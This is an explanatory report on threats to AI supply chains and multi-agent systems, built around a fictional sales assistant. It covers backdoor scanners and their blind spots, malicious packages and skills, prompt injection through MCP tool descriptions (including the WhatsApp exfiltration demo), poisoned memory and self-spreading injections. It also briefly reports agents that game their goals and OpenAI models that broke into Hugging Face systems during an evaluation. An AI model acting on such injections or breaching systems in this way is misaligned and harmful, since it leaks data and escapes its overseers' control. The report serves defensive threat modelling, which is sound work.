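A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A matching hash shows that a company's copy of a dataset is the same as the one someone hashed earlier. This check is useful because some web datasets are only lists of addresses, and the pages can change before the next person downloads them. It does not show that the data was clean when it was first hashed.

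If the publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, the recipient can confirm who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. But if an insider backdoors the weights before the release, the model will still have a valid signature. The recipient also has to keep checking the hash after installation, because an attacker could alter the stored copy later.

A provenance record describes where a dataset or model came from, which earlier version it builds on and what training followed. A buyer can use it to identify which original to compare a checkpoint with and which suppliers to ask about their data. A signature lets the buyer detect later changes to the record, but the buyer still has to trust that its author was honest and left nothing out.

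Some older checkpoint formats could run hidden code when someone opened the file. Newer formats such as safetensors, along with file scanners, address this, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that neither checks how the model behaves once it is running. The paper also argues that nothing can distinguish a backdoor in the weights from any other ability until the trigger appears. The results of Zeng and colleagues contradict this for at least one kind of edit.

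Backdoor scans look for traces left by a particular method of attack. Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that, according to the trade news site AI News, gets a model to leak fragments of its training data, searches them for recurring patterns, reconstructs possible triggers and then classifies the model. It also relies on an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. The tokens of a trigger attend strongly to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. Microsoft tested the method on 47 backdoored models.

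This scanner would probably miss the edited neurons. That attack can work without training, so there may be no poisoned data to leak. The edit also comes after the last attention step, so it doesn't change the attention pattern for a given text. A clean scan is evidence that an attacker didn't use the methods the scanner covers, and a threat model should name those methods.

### Entries for the threat model

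Each dataset and model needs its own entry, because different people can modify each one at different times. Suppose the sales company downloads a fine-tuned model for its assistant and trains it further on old sales reports. The entries might look like this.

| Dataset or model | Source | Writers | Time window | Check | Behaviour if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Public web, through the original developer | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Until the developer copies the page | Ask the developer how it selects and filters data | Treat the model as untrusted and give it fewer permissions |
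| Old sales reports | The company's own files | Sales staff and database administrators | Until the company fixes the training set | Read a sample, search for odd repeated strings, and compare the hash with the reviewed copy | Stop training and return to the last reviewed copy |
| Downloaded checkpoint | A public model site | The publisher, earlier developers and anyone who takes over their accounts | Until download | Verify the signature, compare with the declared original, and run a backdoor scan | Do not install it; use the original developer's release |
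| Weights on the company's server | The company's own storage | Administrators and deployment software | As long as the model is in use | Recompute the hash at every start | Shut down the assistant, restore the approved copy and replace its keys |

The last column covers a check that raises an alarm. A check can also miss a backdoor, so each entry should record what a backdoored model could do undetected. Zeng and colleagues point out that the agent's permissions limit this. If the sales assistant can only read the database and email a fixed list of directors, a backdoor cannot delete records or send records to a competitor. It could still omit a sale from the weekly report whenever a certain customer's name appears, and no restriction on the assistant's tools would prevent that.

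## How do third-party software, tools and vendors add threats?

Even if a model's weights are sound, attackers can reach a company through the software around the model. The sales company's assistant runs on packages that strangers wrote and uses connectors to reach the database and the mail server. It may also load add-ons for new tasks, and some of the company's vendors may hold keys to its accounts. Attackers have already exploited packages, add-ons and vendors, and researchers have demonstrated similar attacks through connectors.

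### Software packages and model files

A package is code that its author has published for others to reuse. Programmers usually install packages with a one-line command from a public registry, such as npm or Python's PyPI. Most packages rely on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so a company that chooses ten packages may end up with hundreds. A package normally runs with the same rights as the program that loads it, so a charting package in the sales assistant could read the assistant's database key.

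The LiteLLM package connects programs to AI models from many providers, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026 someone published two malicious versions on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to servers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

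The maintainers believe the attack started with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that they ran as part of their release process. The attacker uploaded the malicious code straight to PyPI, so a customer who carefully reviewed LiteLLM's public source code would not have found it. As in the Cline attack, the publishing credential failed as a control, because whoever held it could release software under the project's name.

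Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its packages, were not affected because it specified exact versions. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were exposed because another package, such as an agent framework, could have installed the latest version for them.

Model checkpoints in older formats can also contain hidden code. Some of these formats, including Python's pickle, store instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add commands that run as soon as someone loads the file.

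NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, cites 2025 research that found such files on popular sharing sites, where security checks had missed them. It recommends the newer weights-only formats, which rarely have significant downsides. But downloaded models often come with installation scripts or code that prepares their input, and an attacker can hide commands there instead.

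### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes tell programmers to install packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names and register malware under them. Any programmer who later follows the same suggestion installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that collecting the names would cost about $1,160.

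An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package names that commercial models suggested did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The best of the five did no better than the best model in the earlier study. The only open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, was about as accurate as the commercial ones, but smaller open models may still do much worse.

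These figures, from November 2026, replace Churilov's earlier estimates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which wrongly included some correct code. A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for loading it. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but load it as PIL. Churilov suggests that models pick up some false names from tutorials that mix up the two.

All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several AI companies. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names, so most still lead only to an error message. At least one of the 25 contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

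The rate of false names also depends heavily on the prompt. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to provoke false names. Half of the names they flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov counts only names that did not exist when the model suggested them, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

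One control is to check that a package exists before installing it. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names while the model is still writing. Checking only that a name exists stops helping once an attacker has registered it.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the sales assistant depends on 500 components, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. These numbers are only for illustration. Each component has a 99.9% chance of staying safe. If the components are independent, the chance that all 500 stay safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, so:

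chance of at least one compromise = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With 250 components, the chance would be about 22%. Removing packages that the assistant doesn't need is therefore a security measure in itself.

Real components are not independent, because they share maintainers, registries and build tools. If the maintainers are right about Trivy, LiteLLM was compromised because Trivy had been compromised first. Suppose the 500 components form 50 groups of ten, and an attacker who compromises one member of a group always gets the other nine. The chance of any compromise falls to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, but each compromise now affects ten components, so the expected number of compromised components stays at 0.5. When components tend to fail together, the simple sum overstates how often a company will have a compromise and understates how many components will be affected at once.

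The sum also treats all components alike, although some have far better security than others. A compromised component also does not always harm the customer. For example, most companies that use LiteLLM did not install an update during those 40 minutes.

### Tools and connectors

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: the host, the client and the server. The host is the AI application. It contains a client, which requests a list of tools from each server. The server often comes from another company.

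Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language that goes into the model's prompt, so the tool's supplier can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the danger with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and send it in an extra field. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, did so. Cursor asked the user for confirmation, but its dialog did not show the key.

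A week later, on 7 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* described a version of the attack in which a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. The agent was connected to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to a server that the researchers controlled. When the server first started, it offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. On its second start, it sent a new description, which told the agent to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier messages. The agent followed these instructions using the genuine WhatsApp tool. The confirmation box seemed to show a message saying "Hi", and the stolen text was visible only if the user scrolled to the right.

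The one-time approval failed because some applications showed users the description at installation but did not notify them when it changed. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack needed only the text the server sent to the agent.

Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of the approved description and checking it before each use. This would have caught the change, but it would miss a remote server that changes its code while keeping the same description, or one that puts instructions in its results. In a second experiment, the researchers got the agent to leak WhatsApp contacts just by sending the user a message containing instructions, though this was slightly harder and they had to adapt the wording.

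MCP also does not require applications to verify who supplied a tool, according to Anbiaee and colleagues. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, give the example of an attacker who registers a tool with the same name as a legitimate database tool but a higher priority. The sales company's assistant would then send its database queries to the attacker. The approval record therefore needs to link each tool's name to its supplier as well as its description.

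### Add-on marketplaces

Some agents can install add-ons called skills. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' machines. Each skill is a small package containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access it has, which on an ordinary installation can be the whole computer. Most users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

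In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that 335 of them seemed to belong to one campaign. These posed as useful tools, such as a program for summarising YouTube videos, with instructions to install a "prerequisite" first. On Macs, the prerequisite was a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, a smaller share than in the first audit.

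Other counts differ. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another team had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 and found that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite. The totals are rough, but all three sources describe large campaigns that repeated the same few tricks, so they are weak evidence of what a more careful attacker would do.

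Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and attackers inflated the download counts and ratings that users might have relied on. The fake prerequisite also evades a scan of the skill itself, because the malware is stored elsewhere. On Windows, the attackers put it in a password-protected archive that scanners could not open.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub. The system approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers called this "not a silver bullet", since a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through.

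Scanners also often disagree about which skills are malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis by Koc and colleagues of 67,453 skill submissions. Of the skills that at least one of three scanners flagged as malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. A buyer could therefore get a different answer by choosing a different scanner. The figures do not show how many malicious skills each scanner missed, because some of the skills flagged by only one scanner may have been harmless.

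Malicious skills can also be harder to recognise than malicious packages. A package usually runs its malicious code when someone installs or loads it, whereas a skill acts in the middle of a task. *MalSkillBench* notes that a skill can make reading a password file look like a normal login step.

### Vendors that hold access tokens

Many AI services ask to connect to a user's email, calendar or documents. If the user agrees, the account provider gives the service an OAuth token, which lets it act in the user's account without the password. The service keeps the token on its own servers, and a thief who copies it usually gets the same access without a second login step.

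In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, disclosed an attack that came through a service it had never bought. Context.ai had offered a consumer product whose AI agents could make presentations and act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. An intruder later broke into Context.ai's systems and probably stole some users' tokens, including one that gave access to the Google Workspace that Vercel used for email and documents.

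According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. Vercel gives extra protection to variables that customers mark as "sensitive", and the attacker read ones without that mark. Vercel found no tampering with the packages it publishes and closed the incident on 16 October.

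Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai's security failure, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both explanations can be true, because the attack needed the stolen token and the permissions that came with it. The missing control was a company decision about which outside applications could connect to work accounts.

Context.ai's response also shows how slowly a vendor can learn what an intruder has taken. It detected the break-in in March, hired investigators, notified one customer and shut the product down. It learned only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens as well. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February.

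### Why a bill of materials goes out of date

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's packages and their versions, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to require both from their suppliers and keep them up to date. When a package turns out to be malicious, a company can search these lists instead of inspecting every machine.

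A component list made at release, like a system diagram drawn at launch, goes out of date once the agent adds components. In OpenClaw, these can include skills, tool wrappers and the programs that run scripts, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). Suppose the sales company lists every component on the day it launches the assistant. A week later, a manager asks for a map of sales by region, and the assistant installs a skill for drawing maps and a mapping package, which brings in six other packages. The supplier of its email connector also changes a tool description that week. The list now omits eight components, and its entry for the email connector is out of date.

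The company needs a second, run-time record, which the software around the agent updates whenever the agent loads a component. Each entry should give the component's name, supplier, version, hash and time of loading. After the LiteLLM attack, the maintainers shared scripts that search a company's build logs for the two malicious versions. Those scripts could miss a copy that an agent had installed during a task, but the run-time record would include it.

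Even a complete record of the assistant's components would leave out some third-party tools and services. A product's SBOM would normally omit a security scanner such as Trivy, because the scanner helps to build the product but is not part of it. It would also omit a service that an employee had connected to a work account, as happened at Vercel. The company needs separate lists for build tools and for outside applications with access to its accounts.

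### Cisco's supply-chain threat types

Chang and colleagues sort AI supply-chain threats into 22 types in four groups.

| Group | Stated number | Threat types |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact and format vulnerabilities | 7 | Code that runs when a file is loaded; backdoors specific to a file format; altered tokenizers or templates; hidden executable files; misuse of archives or compression; altered metadata; inconsistent formats and poisoned arrays |
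| Model manipulation and tampering | 5 | Poisoned training data; altered weights; malicious adapters or merged models; altered labels; altered snapshots or pieces of a model |
| Dependency and distribution compromise | 5 | Malicious packages or tools; compromised registries or mirrors; lookalike names; replaced or downgraded dependencies; compromised build systems or swapped files |
| Operational and runtime threats | 5 | Code execution on loading; unauthorised system access; unauthorised network access or data theft; copying of the model; evasion of detection; tampering with logs |

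The fourth group has six entries, not the five stated in the report, so the full list has 23. Most of the six are consequences, whereas the first three groups mostly describe how an attacker gets in. The LiteLLM attack, for instance, belongs in the third group because of its cause and in the fourth because credentials were stolen. A team that counted the cause and the consequence as separate threats would overstate its risk.

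The list works well as a set of questions about packages and model files. Cisco has a separate list of 14 MCP threat types for connectors. None of the 22 types specifically describes a vendor losing its customers' access tokens. The closest, unauthorised system access, would not prompt a team to ask which vendors hold such tokens.

### Four controls and their costs

Version pinning means installing only an exact version that the company has chosen. It protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image. To work reliably, pinning must also cover indirect dependencies, and it should use hashes as well as version numbers. Pinning is easy to set up, but the company then has to update each version itself and will miss security fixes if it falls behind. One compromise is to wait a day before installing new releases. This would have avoided both the LiteLLM versions and the malicious Cline release, neither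 of which was available for a full day. The company would need an exception for urgent fixes, which an attacker could try to exploit by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix.

An allow list restricts staff and agents to approved packages, tools and outside applications. It stops an agent from installing a package under an invented name, unless a reviewer has approved that name by mistake. At Vercel, requiring administrators to approve outside applications would probably have blocked the connection to Context.ai, or at least made someone question the "Allow All" permissions. The main drawback is the staff time that reviews take. If reviews take weeks, employees may turn to personal accounts, where the company can see even less. An agent that cannot install new tools will also fail at some tasks. Approved components can also become unsafe later, and many companies would have approved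 LiteLLM before March.

Tokens that expire quickly, for example after an hour, limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. But many services also store a longer-lasting refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens automatically. An intruder who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access until someone revokes it. Applications also need code to renew short-lived tokens, and a failed renewal can interrupt the service. Narrower permissions limit what a thief can do while a token is still valid. If the Vercel employee had given Context.ai access to a single folder, the thief could have reached much less data.

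In a vendor review, the customer checks a supplier's security before signing a contract. NCSC New Zealand recommends examining how vendors handle vulnerabilities, continuing to monitor the vendors afterwards, and writing security requirements and audit rights into contracts. A thorough review takes time from both sides, and a small vendor may not have the staff to answer every customer's questions. A contract can require prompt notice of a breach, but in March Context.ai did not yet know that the intruder had taken tokens, so it could not have reported the theft. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so a review that began with Vercel's list of suppliers would have missed it.

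## What changes when AI agents act alone and with one another?

The intruder who got into Vercel had to steal a token first, but an attacker who can get an instruction into an agent's prompt may not have to steal anything, because the agent already has its own credentials. When a company runs several agents that pass tasks, messages and files to one another, one agent can also build on another's mistake.

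### How an instruction becomes an action

A model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account. The application puts the invoice into the prompt, the model responds with a request to use the payment tool, and the application runs the request with the agent's key. The bank receives a valid order from an authorised customer, with nothing in it to show that the account number came from a hidden instruction.

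The agent in this example is a confused deputy, a highly privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. In ordinary software, programmers can usually fix this flaw by making the program check whose request it is serving. David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because it cannot separate instructions from data, and concludes that designers should limit what a confused agent can do.

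The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a fictional organisation whose AI agent approves purchases and writes to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool can do little by itself, but the attacker uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

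As with Cline's issue-sorting workflow, a review of the tool alone would have missed the danger, which depended on what the procurement agent could do.

An agent can become a confused deputy through an ordinary request, without any hidden text. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to any file, so it deletes the logs, even though the employee is not in the IT group allowed to do so. The system checked the agent's permissions when it should have checked the employee's.

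### Outdated permissions and poisoned memory

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. The agencies give the example of a customer support agent with a third-party scheduling component, which the organisation grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on the stored approval, so the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request. The attacker can also move on to the billing and refund agents because they share an environment with the support agent. The WhatsApp attack in the previous section exploited a similar gap, since the tool's description changed after the user had approved it.

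Memory can preserve an attack in the same way. If the sales assistant reads a file with the comment "managers want the Leeds branch left out of comparisons" and saves this as a note, the instruction will come back every week. By then it is no longer linked to the salesperson who wrote it and looks like something a manager once said. Deleting the original file would not remove the note.

### Harm without an attacker

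The uptime agent from the first section turns off security updates without any hostile text prompting it. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieves the goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose. A filter for prompt injection would not catch this, so a threat modeller would have to ask which harmful actions would help the agent reach its target and whether it has permission to take them.

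In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models, pursuing an evaluation task and without malicious intent, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Agents that each behave well can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems, for example when the agents share a computing cluster or a queue for software changes. Their users may want different things, and often no agent is in charge of the group.

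### What agents pass to one another

Suppose the sales company replaces its assistant with four agents. A planner divides up the manager's request, a reader searches the files, a writer drafts the report and sends it, and a checker looks for mistakes. The company now has to consider what each agent accepts from the others.

If the planner accepts everything the reader reports, anyone who controls the reader can influence the planner and, through it, the writer. The attacker benefits from trust that the company meant only for the reader. In the procurement example, the damage would have spread in the same way because the other agents relied on the procurement agent.

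Privileges can also grow as agents delegate. The checker only needs to read the draft, but if the software gives every new agent the permissions of the agent that created it, the checker may be able to send email too. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls this unsafe delegation escalation and gives the example of a verifier that starts carrying out tasks because it inherited the permissions to do so. A related danger is that an agent carrying out a request prepared by another agent may lack the context to see that the request came from untrusted data (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*).

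Errors travel along the same routes. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that picks the wrong customer number out of a conversation and passes it to a second agent, which retrieves the wrong person's account. A verifier does not always catch such errors. In an example from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, an agent makes up a software function, and the verifier accepts it because the agent has a good record.

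Goals can change as agents restate them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had agents pass messages along a chain. After several transfers, a message about agents' dependence on American technology had become a note about their dependence on x86 processors and Linux, though nobody had tampered with it. A manager's request to "compare the branches fairly" could drift just as far, even if each agent faithfully carried out the version it received.

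An attacker can also forge a message, alter a genuine one or send it twice. The salesperson in the first section carried out a replay attack by submitting the same signed file twice. Authentication and unique message numbers can protect against forged and repeated messages, but not against a false statement that a genuine agent sends in a valid message.

### Identity and messages in MCP and A2A

Two protocols handle much of this traffic. MCP, explained in the previous section, connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, an A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a structured file that lists what it can do. Another agent reads the card, sends the first agent a task and receives the finished work. The agents can authenticate each other through OAuth 2.0, and they use signed tokens.

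| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | An agent to tools and data | An agent to other agents |
| How an agent learns what is available | Tool descriptions from each server | Agent cards |
| Threat to identity | A tool from the wrong supplier runs under a familiar name | An impostor uses a stolen token, or a card that imitates another agent's |
| Threat to messages | A tool's description or result contains instructions | An authenticated agent sends a false or hostile task or result |
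| Remaining gap | The protocol does not require applications to tie a tool to its supplier | Authentication identifies the sender but does not vouch for the content |

A2A has the stronger identity provisions, at least in its specification. Neither protocol can make a message's content safe, because the receiving model still processes it as text that may contain instructions. The company should therefore treat a task from a supplier's agent much as it would an email from that supplier.

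The company also has less control once agents belong to different organisations. It can stop accepting messages from a supplier's agent, but it cannot inspect that agent's prompt or reduce its permissions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. They conclude that the controls become harder for the deploying company to apply at each stage.

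### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Suppose one of the company's agents can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside, while another can email outsiders but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record by itself. If the two exchange messages, however, they can do so together:

- read records → no leak
- send outside email → no leak
- read records AND send outside email → leak

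*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves in general that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden ability separately may reach it when they combine their abilities. The smallest example needs three abilities, as here. The proof matters more for how people diagram systems than for its mathematics. A diagram with arrows from one ability to another cannot show this danger, because an arrow from "read records" to "leak" would mean that reading alone is enough. An attack tree can show it with an AND branch, which means that the abilities are needed together.

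The theorem shows that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent was approved individually, but not that most groups are unsafe. A company can still list the combined abilities of all agents that exchange data and look for dangerous pairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises companies to test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation.

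Besides combining their permissions, agents that work together can make one another easier to deceive. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that a strong agent could resist a forgery when it worked alone but accept it when a cheaper agent did the reading. They tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each had to answer 180 two-choice questions about fictional events by searching a folder of documents that contained the genuine record and at least one forgery. Every forgery had two giveaways: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had.

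In some runs the main agent read the documents itself, and in others it had to rely on a sub-agent that searched the folder and reported back. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as the main model and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 for the sub-agent, while Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. These are the numbers of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery produced a wrong answer.

| Product and forgery | Main model alone | Cheaper model alone | Main model with cheaper sub-agent | Main model with equally strong sub-agent |
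|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong sub-agent caused almost no errors, and neither did delegating to a cheaper one when the folder held no forgery, so delegation alone doesn't explain the errors. When Opus read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the important clue, a missing reference line, in all 180 runs. Haiku, the cheaper sub-agent, mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus then answered wrongly in 54 of the 84 runs where Haiku's report left the clue out, but also in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. The omission therefore probably explains part of the effect, but not all of it. With the single false note, leaving out the clue made no clear difference.

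The paper's title overstates its results. With five forged documents, the pair made far fewer errors than Haiku did alone, although 18 of the pair's errors were on questions that Haiku alone had answered correctly. The effect also depends on a forgery that the strong model catches and the cheaper one misses. When the forgery was an official-looking correction notice, Codex's main model alone got 172 of the 180 questions wrong, so delegation could add at most eight more errors.

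Wang and Mannby also forced the main agents to delegate, whereas in normal use they can choose to read the files themselves. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search. Explicit instructions to AI readers failed wherever the researchers tried them. Ordinary-looking false records worked better, which is a problem for a company whose main defence is a filter for suspicious commands.

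### How far instructions spread

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether a poisoned memory could travel between assistants that never contact each other. It simulated 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 people. Each person had an assistant running in OpenClaw with its own private memory and files. The assistants were connected only through documents that people shared and asked their assistants to read or write.

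The attacker planted instructions in one document. An assistant that read it might save the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction to send every new document to an outside service before sharing it. The service returned the document with a copy of the attack added. A colleague's assistant that read the document could then repeat the cycle. The attacker's goals ranged from making the assistant prefer a soft drink to making it repeatedly run software the attacker chose.

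The goal reached the memories of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Not all of these assistants could spread the goal further. With DeepSeek, for instance, only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to do so.

Small differences between models matter a great deal over a long chain. If the original document infects an assistant with probability s, and each later transfer succeeds with probability p, then:

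chance of reaching the hth assistant in a chain = s × p^(h−1)

For Luna, s was 0.80 and the researchers estimated p at 0.71, so the predicted chance of reaching a fourth assistant is 0.80 × 0.71³, or about 29%. For DeepSeek, with s at 1.00 and p at 0.98, it is about 94%. The observed rates were lower, at 24% and 76%, largely because some workflows ended while the attack was still spreading.

Clearing an infected assistant's memory would not necessarily end an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the attack again by reading a document that carries it. In one simulation with 30 assistants, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps.

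These results come from a determined attacker and a poorly guarded system. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. All the assistants in a workflow ran the same model, so the attack never had to spread from one model to another. OpenClaw's default settings allowed connections to any public website and did not screen what the assistants saved.

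Papadopoulos and colleagues studied attacks that spread by persuasion. In their main experiment on spread, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, then lost its conversation history and kept only its files. The newly infected agent then met another clean one. An automated search found messages that could make agents carry out an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files, and pass the message on.

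How often the message spread depended heavily on where an agent saved it. Agents infected the next agent in 55% of attempts when they copied the message into a file that the application adds to their standing instructions at the start of every session. Agents that saved it in another file succeeded in only 17%, usually because they never brought it up in the next session. An agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions is therefore much more likely to spread the message.

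Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and an infected copy deleted the instructions and warned the other agent. But a model's general ability did not reliably predict its susceptibility, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers searched for messages that could overcome it. The method also failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found attempts but none that had spread widely. They call the risk real but currently limited.

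### How far errors spread

A false statement can spread between agents without an instruction to copy itself, because agents reuse each other's work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent in a team. In five of the six popular frameworks they tested for building such teams, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

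How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a supervisor hands out work, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A threat model should therefore give the most attention to agents whose output many others rely on.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Suppose β is the chance that an agent accepts a claim from one colleague in a given round. If k colleagues repeat the claim, then:

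chance of accepting it = 1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where every agent hears from every other, the estimated chance that one colleague passes on the claim (β) is 37%. With three colleagues, the chance that at least one passes it on is 75%. Their agreement has the same effect as independent confirmation, even though all three may be repeating the same mistake.

An error tends to grow at first if β × ρ exceeds δ, where δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a team of five where everyone hears from the other four, ρ is 4 and β × ρ is 1.48, far above the estimated δ of 0.025. The researchers treat this rule as a rough guide and do not recommend using it to predict the risk of a particular system.

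Placing the notice in the first agent's instructions gave it unusual authority. A bare false claim inserted as a message rarely affected the final result, but the same claim presented as company policy corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

Errors do not always grow when agents revise each other's work. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 500 chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B answered questions from ten fields and then revised each other's answers. In chains of three agents, the average score for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements, fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions seem to have removed some correct material along with the errors.

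The two studies' results probably differ because of what the later agents could check. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question, and the models could compare the answers with their own general knowledge. The agents in the study by Xie and colleagues had no such knowledge to check where a fictional project kept its data. Most of the sales company's figures, such as what the Leeds branch sold last week, are also missing from a model's training data, so a checker that cannot query the database can do little more than judge whether a number looks plausible.

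### What each control interrupts

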